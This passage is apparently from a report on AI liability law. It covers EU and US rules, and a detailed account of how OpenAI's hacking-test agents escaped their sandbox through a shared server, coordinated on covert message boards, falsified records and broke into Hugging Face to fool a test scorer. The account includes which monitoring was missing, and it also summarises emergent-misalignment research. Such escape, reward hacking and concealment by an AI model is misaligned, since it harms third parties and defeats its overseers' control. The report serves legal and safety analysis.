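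Both developers and deployers can be liable. A deployer that sells an AI agent under its own name counts as the agent's manufacturer, and the developer of the model inside it counts as the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model causes the harm, the victim can claim full compensation from either. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim, so the licences that Nissenbaum objected to would not protect them. Blaming a contractor would not protect them either, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

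Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their hands. Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer stays in control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. It can't use this defence if the defect came from one of its updates, or from the lack of an update that safety required. AI developers keep changing their models after release. If a future update made a chatbot so sycophantic that a user suffered a recognised psychological injury, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the original version was safe.

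Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Nobody programmed Matthias's robot dog to gallop, but the family of the child it ran into could argue that people are entitled to expect a robot dog not to teach itself to do so. The executive left waiting for Matthias's lift would get nothing, because victims can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and for the financial losses that result from these, but not for a missed meeting.

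The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can protect any trade secrets in it. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused the harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

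A manufacturer still has a defence if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. The defence depends on the knowledge that existed, so a developer gains nothing by ignoring published research. It might still argue that nobody could have discovered a strange emergent behaviour. Whether that argument succeeds will depend on how broadly the court describes the defect. For example, researchers have known about reward hacking for years, but they may never have seen a model do it in a particular way. Member states can also withdraw this defence in some circumstances, so the outcome may vary by country.

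Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive even if it had been in force in July, because only natural persons can. Financial losses caused by AI agents also fall largely outside it. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, contrasts a company's duty to pay for injuries with JPMorgan's position, which leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses. The directive does not change that when customers lose money without an injury or property damage.

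A separate AI liability directive might have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue over AI under national laws that require fault. It would have kept that requirement but let courts presume in some cases that the defendant's fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

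The test incidents of 2026 revived the debate. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that politicians are now arguing about harm done during testing as well as after release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's centrist allies in the European Parliament disagreed in October about whether to bring back AI liability rules. One member of the Parliament, from the Greens, remarked that nobody calls a phone charger "innovative" when it blows up in someone's home.

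### Proposals in the United States

U.S. states set most liability rules, and people harmed by AI usually have to prove negligence or a defect. California already stops defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but this removes a defense and doesn't make them pay regardless of fault.

In October 2026 the Trump administration embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House preferred lawsuits to new regulations, but experts warned that existing law might not cover agents that act on their own.

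The SAFE AI Act, proposed by three members of the House of Representatives, would address that doubt. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers have distanced themselves from failures by calling them "unintended", but that description would not excuse them under this rule.

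Negligence law already covers unintended harm if the victim can prove the developer was careless. The rule would therefore add most if developers had to pay even when they had taken reasonable care.

The proposal is still at an early stage and is not law. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, its only backer from her party. They published an outline on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they emphasised safety requirements, incident reports and civil penalties payable to the government, and did not mention payments to victims. They released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

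Other members of Congress have proposed narrower changes. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would instead have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published information about how they trained their models (VentureBeat, 2025).

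At least one leading developer has accepted the general idea. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a policy blueprint in which the developer endorsed liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. The institute thought this liability would give the blueprint's other obligations consequences. But the developer stated it only as a principle and left lawmakers the hard work of turning it into a usable standard.

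### Innovation and insurance

The most common objection to strict liability is that it discourages innovation. Critics often cite small aircraft as an example. Cessna stopped making its light piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. It resumed production in the 1990s, after Congress barred most claims over planes more than 18 years old.

Liability can also encourage research. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers facing low or moderate liability costs did more product research as those costs rose, presumably to make their products safer. Research fell only when the costs were very high. Supporters of strict liability can also argue that it is meant to stop projects that do more harm than good.

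Insurance is a harder problem. Insurers set prices from past losses, but there have been few large AI accidents. They also rely on accidents happening to different customers at different times. If thousands of businesses use the same model, a single flaw could harm all of them in a week.

Without insurance, a developer can lose no more than it owns. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has only $150 million. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces its expected loss by 1 percent of that, or $1.5 million a year. The precaution costs $2 million, so the developer will skip it. Under negligence, the same developer would take the precaution, because that removes a 2 percent chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $3 million a year. So strict liability can produce less care than negligence when a developer is too poor to pay for the harm it might do.

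Lawmakers can require such companies to carry insurance. The Price-Anderson Act has required this of nuclear power plant operators in the United States since 1957, and they now also contribute to a shared fund if an accident exceeds their cover. But the act limits their total liability, so the public still bears part of the risk. Weil suggests that courts instead award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A developer would then pay for the risk of a disaster while it still had the money.

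### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose internal numbers anyone can download. The principle that those who benefit from an activity should bear its burdens applies less clearly to the developer of such a model, who may earn nothing from most copies and can neither monitor nor recall them. A university group that gave away a useful model might face claims involving people it had never heard of. If keeping models private were the only safe choice, strict liability would favour large companies that sell access to their own.

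The EU exempts free and open-source software that is not developed or supplied commercially. A company that puts an exempt model into a paid product is liable for the product's defects, including those that come from the model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer.

These rules work well when a deployer adds the dangerous part, but less well when a user downloads a commercial company's model, removes its safeguards and uses it to hurt someone. The developer would say that the user created the defect. The victim could answer that the safeguards were already too easy to remove when the company released the model. Any such claim has to account for the developer's inability to fix copies that other people already hold.

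### Benefits that nobody pays for

Developers could also object that they receive only a small part of the value they create. OpenAI published its geometry proof for anyone to use, and mathematicians who build on it will owe the company nothing. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. If a company has to pay for all the harm it does but is paid for only a little of the good, the rule treats harm and good unequally.

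The objection can reverse Shavell's conclusion. The example above favoured him by assuming that the agents earned the developer $4 million a year and benefited nobody else. Suppose they also provide $10 million a year in free benefits to other people. The agents are now worth $14 million a year and cost $5 million, so the world is $9 million better off. Strict liability would still leave the developer with a $1 million loss, so the developer would shut them down, but under negligence it would keep them running.

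Supporters of strict liability reply that the people who get the free benefits are often not the people who suffer the harm, so it seems unfair to leave a hacking victim uncompensated because AI has helped mathematicians. They add that governments can reward useful research with grants or prizes and still make companies pay for harm. They also argue that developers escape paying for many harms, such as the time teachers spend dealing with AI-written homework, and that a company that publishes a proof benefits from the publicity, which attracts customers and investors.

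The legal scholar Keith Hylton suggests comparing the risks an activity imposes on outsiders with the benefits it gives them. Strict liability makes sense when the risks are far greater, and negligence is better when the two are closer. By that test, different rules could apply to different parts of the same company. A model that proves theorems on an isolated computer offers outsiders large benefits at little risk. An attack test run with fewer safeguards than usual exposes them to much more danger, although its results may help others defend themselves.

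American vaccine law offers a compromise. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market, even though vaccines also protect people who never pay for one. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault. A tax on each dose, currently 75 cents for every disease it prevents, pays for the fund. Lawmakers could finance a similar fund for AI accidents with a small charge on model use. But a flat charge would give developers little reason to be careful, because a developer that skipped safety tests would pay the same rate as one that ran them.

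## Could the failures have been foreseen?

Anyone who wants to blame a developer has to ask what it foresaw, although a court applying strict liability hardly needs to. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test case because OpenAI published a dated account of what its staff had noticed beforehand.

### The break-in

In early July 2026 OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a collection of 898 puzzles. In each puzzle, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they could all install software from the same internal server. Some agents that were stuck found that they could leave messages for each other on that server and reach the internet through it.

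Between July 11 and July 13, agents used login details found online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its servers and copy private data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them study its records on its premises for six days.

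### What OpenAI said

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It reported a failure and praised the models' skill in the same sentence. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI gave a better reason for mentioning the models' skill, which was that people who defend computer systems needed to know about it.

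Altman made OpenAI the subject of his sentence when he wrote, "We had a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Two weeks later, a group of state attorneys general criticized OpenAI with an adjective the company had itself used, writing of its "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

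An unprecedented event can still be foreseeable. The first Moon landing was unprecedented, and NASA had planned it for years.

In a blog post published alongside a technical report on August 26, OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". Wijk and colleagues support this claim about the agents' instructions, since OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw. But people at OpenAI had decided to run the test with fewer safeguards and to restart it after earlier trouble.

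OpenAI also wrote in the post that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, published the same day, OpenAI wrote "could have" instead. So in the post OpenAI admitted that staff were wrong not to act earlier, but in the report it admitted only that they had a chance to.

People who know how an episode ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. The best protection against this hindsight bias is to look at what OpenAI's staff saw at the time and what they did about it.

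### Signals before the break-in

OpenAI's technical report and blog post give these dates.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file. | OpenAI reports no response. |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the internal server. | At about this time, one team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access. |
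| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator rights over the server and probed the network. | A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents caused the server to fail. | Staff found signs of the takeover, rebuilt the server and reported a flaw to the company that makes its software. |
| July 7 | | Staff resumed the hacking tests. |
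| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not detect the activity until July 19. |

The June 27 alert is the most damaging entry because the responders understood much of what they saw. They worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. But OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant.

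One part of the company therefore knew something that another part needed to know. The leaders' ignorance partly excuses them as individuals, but it is a poor excuse for OpenAI, which was responsible for getting warnings to the people who could act on them. OpenAI's position resembles that of John, who pressed the wrong button after throwing away the booklet that would have told him what the button did.

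Staff responded to the trouble in July by removing the shared login details that agents had misused and blocking the route to administrator rights. But they seem to have treated the episode mainly as a software fault they could repair, and less as a sign that the agents would look for another way out. Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight (UTC) on July 8.

### California's case

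California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who also objected to blaming machines, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their usual safeguards, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that they had got out. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief".

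OpenAI's account supports much of this. The company confirms that it reduced the safeguards, that the software it uses to monitor models' reasoning did not run on these tests, and that some staff had seen agents break the rules. Its account gives less support to Bonta's claim that an internal culture of putting growth before safety caused the attack. Bonta also writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, but OpenAI says its own alert on July 19 started the investigation and staff made the connection to the attack the next day. Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI had contacted it on July 17 to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

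Earlier warnings from outside and inside OpenAI also help the state's case. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers had predicted incidents like this for years, and that many people dismissed them as alarmist. OpenAI had described part of the danger itself. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, updated in April 2025, defines a "critical" risk as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems "without human intervention". But that definition is about what a model can do, and a model with this skill might never use it unless somebody asked.

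Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The value of this number as evidence depends on when the incidents happened and when OpenAI learned of them. If staff knew about dozens of them before July 7, they had ample warning. If they discovered most of them while investigating the break-in, the number shows how widespread the problem was but not what anyone could have foreseen. Its value also depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control, which could range from a forbidden web search to an attack.

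### OpenAI's case

OpenAI first responded to the lawsuit in an email to the Associated Press on the day Bonta filed it. The company complained that the state had singled it out, and told Boone that since July it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond in court after receiving a complaint, so a press statement doesn't show the whole defence. But OpenAI's published accounts already contain the main arguments it could use.

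One argument that the failures could not have been foreseen is that nothing like this attack had happened before. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown's CSET, called it "the highest level of autonomy that we've seen" from a language model used for hacking, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Before it knew whose agents were responsible, Hugging Face had described the attack as "different from anything we had handled before", Scientific American reported.

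The qualification "first known" is necessary because Anthropic later found that one of its own models had broken into a real organisation's systems in January. Nobody had noticed at the time, so OpenAI could not have taken it as a warning.

OpenAI's second argument is that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. This is a good reason not to blame OpenAI for failing to repair those particular flaws. It is a weaker defence of the test, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could discover and exploit flaws. If they were very good at it, the software that isolated them was an obvious place for them to succeed. The models had also got through the same server in May and June.

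OpenAI also says the attack took "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. But OpenAI had reason to know about each of these. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs might be impossible to exploit as intended, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model in the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents, and one team had seen the messages in May. The combination is less surprising to someone who knows that all three are present, although it takes some imagination to predict their combined effect.

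The persistence also makes the failure harder to separate from the capability. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for solving complex problems and would presumably take credit for it if the model spent days on a proof. In the hacking tests, agents that worked longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the message board.

OpenAI can also point to its openness. It informed Hugging Face the day after its own alert and the public the day after that, and most of the evidence against it comes from its own report. Bonta disputes that openness too, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Whoever is right, openness after an accident is not evidence about what the company could have foreseen.

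The safeguards OpenAI has added since July are further evidence of what it could have done. It has extended its monitoring to tests like these, and the most severe alerts now call in staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it had learned from the attack.

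In experiments after the incident, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. If that figure is accurate, those protections would have prevented more than 99 percent of such attacks in the experiments. OpenAI's reason for leaving some protections off was to measure the models' full skill, but that reason does not apply to monitoring, because monitoring an agent need not lower its score.

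Courts are usually reluctant to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness, because doing so might discourage companies from making repairs. The new safeguards show that precautions were possible, but whether OpenAI should have taken them by July 7 depends on what it knew then.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI wrote in July that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check whether they had found the flag in the permitted way.

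The scorer in OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not raise their scores.

This motive makes the particular attack harder to foresee. A careful manager might have worried that agents would steal answers, but probably not that hundreds of them would break into a company to study a check that did not exist. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Still, the attack was a form of reward hacking, and OpenAI itself cited work on that subject from a decade earlier.

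*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists things Cotra had not expected before the investigation, including the number of agents, how much they communicated, their motive, their willingness to help each other and their efforts to falsify their own records. Six months earlier, Cotra writes, a typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved a single agent that changed the tests used to check its work or opened a forbidden answer file.

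Cotra's surprise is good evidence that the attack went beyond what outside experts expected. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI expected, because its staff knew more. Several researchers there told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

The investigation cannot establish whether OpenAI was careless. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to assess how good its safeguards and response were, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report. Because the records were so long, they also relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues warned that it may have described the attacking agents' reasoning too charitably.

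### How broadly to describe the failure

Much of the disagreement between California and OpenAI comes from describing the same event at different levels of detail.

| Description of the failure | Evidence that existed by July 7 | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| A model cheats on a test. | Researchers had studied reward hacking for about ten years. | Yes |
| Agents in a hacking test get onto the internet and communicate without permission. | Agents had done both in May, and some staff had noticed. | Yes |
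| Agents use that access to break into another organisation's systems. | The models were skilled hackers. In May, agents had used strangers' exposed login details on Hugging Face, though OpenAI does not say that staff knew this at the time. | Probably |
| About 700 agents attack Hugging Face together to learn how a test is scored. | Nothing similar was publicly known. | No |

Bonta is right about the first two descriptions and has a good argument for the third. OpenAI's claim of novelty is strongest for the last. In *Hughes*, Lord Reid described the boy's accident as a burn rather than an explosion, which is about as specific as the third description.

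One way to choose the right level of description is to ask whether a careful person could have acted on it. A warning that AI might do something harmful is too vague, because the only precaution it suggests is not using AI. A prediction as exact as the last row is more than anyone needs. But someone who thought that agents might get out through the shared server again, and might then attack someone, would have had reason to disconnect the server or watch the agents closely. OpenAI had enough evidence to think this by July 5.

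If expecting a strong model to solve some open problem is enough foresight to earn credit, then OpenAI also had enough foresight to deserve blame when it resumed the tests. On the published record, OpenAI's least defensible decision was to restart them without monitoring the agents' reasoning. Bonta's word "entirely" is still too strong, because the size and purpose of the attack surprised even specialists in such behaviour.

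### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is more plausibly a real surprise. The term means that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly more generally. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

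The wider misbehaviour did not appear when Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user had a good reason to ask for insecure code, such as teaching a class on security. The model seems to have learned from the apparent purpose of the code as well as from the code itself. OpenAI repeated the experiment, according to Qureshi's interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the original study. The written reasoning of OpenAI's model included a statement that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

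Betley and colleagues discovered the effect "by accident" and found it "very unexpected", as quoted in *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that, before the experiments, researchers asked AI safety experts whether narrow harmful training would have broad effects, and that the experts failed to predict the result. That timing cannot be right for an accidental discovery, so the survey more likely took place between the discovery and publication. Even so, it is better evidence of surprise than a company's own statement after an accident, because the experts had no failure to excuse.

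A general expectation that training has strange side effects would have been too vague to help anyone foresee this one. A careful developer who trained a model on insecure code in 2024 would have checked whether it wrote insecure code, but would have had no particular reason to ask it about enslaving humans. If the model had then given a user malicious medical advice, the developer would have had a good excuse.

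Some harmful training data might also pass a careful inspection. In another study that Evans discussed with Qureshi, researchers trained a model on 90 facts about a person, such as a favourite composer. Anyone who checked the facts one at a time would have found nothing wrong, but together they matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him.

### After publication

A developer who does the same thing today no longer has that excuse. Betley and colleagues described the danger, showed that the apparent purpose of the training examples matters, and developed automatic tests for the wider misbehaviour. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* reports that signs of misalignment appeared inside models when as little as 5 percent of the training data was harmful, while the best tests of behaviour detected nothing until the share reached about 50 percent. A developer who trains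 a model on flawed code can now foresee the kind of failure and look for it, even though nobody can predict how the model will respond to a particular user.

The Hugging Face incident has had the same effect on hacking tests. OpenAI now tells the industry to assume that "models may be able to find novel vulnerabilities" and attack the systems that contain them. A company that has read this warning and still relies on a single server to keep its agents off the internet can hardly call the next escape unforeseeable. OpenAI would have even less excuse, since it wrote the warning. Bonta alleges that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks by its agents since July. If any of those attacks began after August 26, OpenAI can no longer argue that they were too novel to foresee.

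Other developers' secrets and oversights matter for the same reason. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents only in the weeks after the attack. If Anthropic had noticed its January incident at once and disclosed it, OpenAI would have known six months earlier that a model under test could break into a real organisation.

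Publication also gives critics evidence against the company that publishes. Bonta's lawsuit concerns events that OpenAI had described in detail. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again, and that this influenced how they wrote and edited theirs. If courts and the public asked only what a developer knew, a company could protect itself by not looking. Asking what a careful developer would have found out removes much of that protection, because a company that runs no monitoring is then answerable for what monitoring would have shown.

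## How courts and jurors treat the claim that the AI did it

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own. The ban, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025), applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The law firm Baker Botts reads this as covering the whole supply chain, from the developer of a model to a business that bought a finished product and knows little about how it works.

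### What AB 316 forbids

In *Hughes*, Lord Reid allowed that an unexpected event, such as a falling ceiling, might count as the cause of harm instead of the defendant's carelessness. Under AB 316, a developer may not blame its own AI in this way.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis of the bill, describes an imaginary case. XYZ Corp. makes navigation software for self-driving cars and advertises it as highly reliable and extensively tested. To save money, the company skipped several safety protocols and did not properly test how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and severely injures a pedestrian.

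The pedestrian has to prove that XYZ owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the injury. XYZ cannot defend itself by arguing that the software decided to accelerate. It can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For instance, it could argue that better testing would not have prevented the crash, that no careful company would have thought to test for such a closure, or that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override.

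The forbidden argument is fairly similar to the permitted ones. A developer can't argue that it isn't responsible because the AI acted on its own, but it can argue that it wasn't careless because nobody could have predicted that the AI would act this way. Both arguments rely on the AI's unpredictability, but the second requires the company to show what its staff knew and did. OpenAI could therefore still argue in a California court that the size and purpose of the Hugging Face attack were unforeseeable.

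The legislature's own analysis describes the bill as meant to rule out the argument that an AI acted "unforeseeably", although the Senate had just amended the text to protect evidence about foreseeability. Courts normally start with the text, so the amendment will probably matter more than the analysis.

### The debate over the bill

The Children's Advocacy Institute, a legal group at the University of San Diego that co-sponsored the bill, compared AI to a dangerous dog, because a negligent owner cannot blame the dog for a bite. In its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), the institute added that an AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so a victim who could blame only the AI would get nothing. It also expected the bill to reduce litigation, because companies with large legal budgets could no longer spend years litigating an undecided question.

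The letter gives one example of a company that seemed to treat its chatbot as having a will of its own. A researcher told Glimpse AI that its chatbot had urged suicide on a user who claimed to be a child. The company declined to act and called moderating such conversations "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts".

TechNet, which represents technology executives, opposed the bill, warning that it risked imposing strict liability. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, also opposed it, calling it premature because lawmakers would be deciding which defenses to bar before anyone had settled when plaintiffs can sue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) rejected TechNet's objection because the bill does not change what a plaintiff has to prove. It also raised the question of what victims could do if companies were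 free to blame their tools.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce made a better argument in a joint letter to the Senate. They accepted the bill's purpose but feared that judges might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to foreseeability or another party's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that defendants could still present such evidence. The Senate later wrote that assurance into the bill, and the Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the change had removed the opposition. The Assembly had first passed the bill by 70 votes to 1, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final vote of 78 to 0.

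It is not clear how much AB 316 changes. The Assembly committee called the autonomy defence "theoretical" and doubted that it would have succeeded anyway. It also foresaw a harder case, in which an AI does something its owner did not want and nobody can trace the action to a human design choice. AB 316 stops the company from blaming the AI in such a case, but the victim still has to show that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. If nobody was careless and no product was defective, the victim may lose even if the company never mentions autonomy.

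### A refund that Air Canada did not offer

California's lawmakers most often cited an example from Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of their ticket date. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused a refund.

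Moffatt claimed $880 (Canadian). In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, and said its contract terms protected it.

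Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is Rivers's summary of an argument that Air Canada had barely explained, but people often quote it as though the airline had used it. The California Senate committee did so, following a news report, and Baker Botts also attributes the argument to the airline. The best-known example of a company blaming its AI is therefore weaker than it sounds.

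Rivers ruled that a chatbot is part of the airline's website and that it makes no difference whether information comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Rivers also found that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. The argument about contract terms failed because Air Canada never produced the contract. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

The ruling decided a small claim and does not bind other courts. Air Canada was also the deployer, and it did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but he had no evidence of what care it had taken. A company that documented its testing might have done better, though probably not on a question about its own refund policy.

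### Character.AI's chatbots

Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, let users talk to chatbots that imitated fictional characters and celebrities. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her claims included defective design, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

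The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that supported Garcia, notes in its *Litigation Case Study* that the company had marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive". Garcia argued that the chatbots' likeness to people was the defect. According to her complaint, they stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted they were real people.

The company made two arguments that AB 316 would not have ruled out, rather than arguing that a chatbot was responsible for its own words. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains the first, that software is not a tangible good, so product liability does not apply. The second was that the chatbots' words are speech, which users have a First Amendment right to receive. If the second argument is correct, it could defeat most such claims, however much control a company had over its product.

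In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, summarises the ruling as treating the app as a product when the harm comes from its design, but not when it comes from the ideas it expresses. Conway was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbots to video games and social media but had not explained why words generated by a language model should count as speech.

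Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to sue it anyway, as the maker of a component and for knowingly assisting. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies. Google's own researchers had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a model's text. Google's caution looked responsible in 2021, but it became evidence that Google knew of the danger when it later supplied the founders' new company with computing power.

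A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway's ruling does not establish that any of this happened. No jury will decide whether it did, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

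The main questions remain open. According to an analysis from AEI, an American think tank, they include whether chatbots are products, whether chatbots can cause a suicide that has many other possible causes, and whether their output is protected speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories such as Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope.

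### Blaming the user

Defendants who cannot blame the AI can still blame its user. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had discussed his plans with ChatGPT for months. His parents alleged that the product was defective and that OpenAI had been negligent and had failed to warn of its dangers. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages in the conversations for self-harm.

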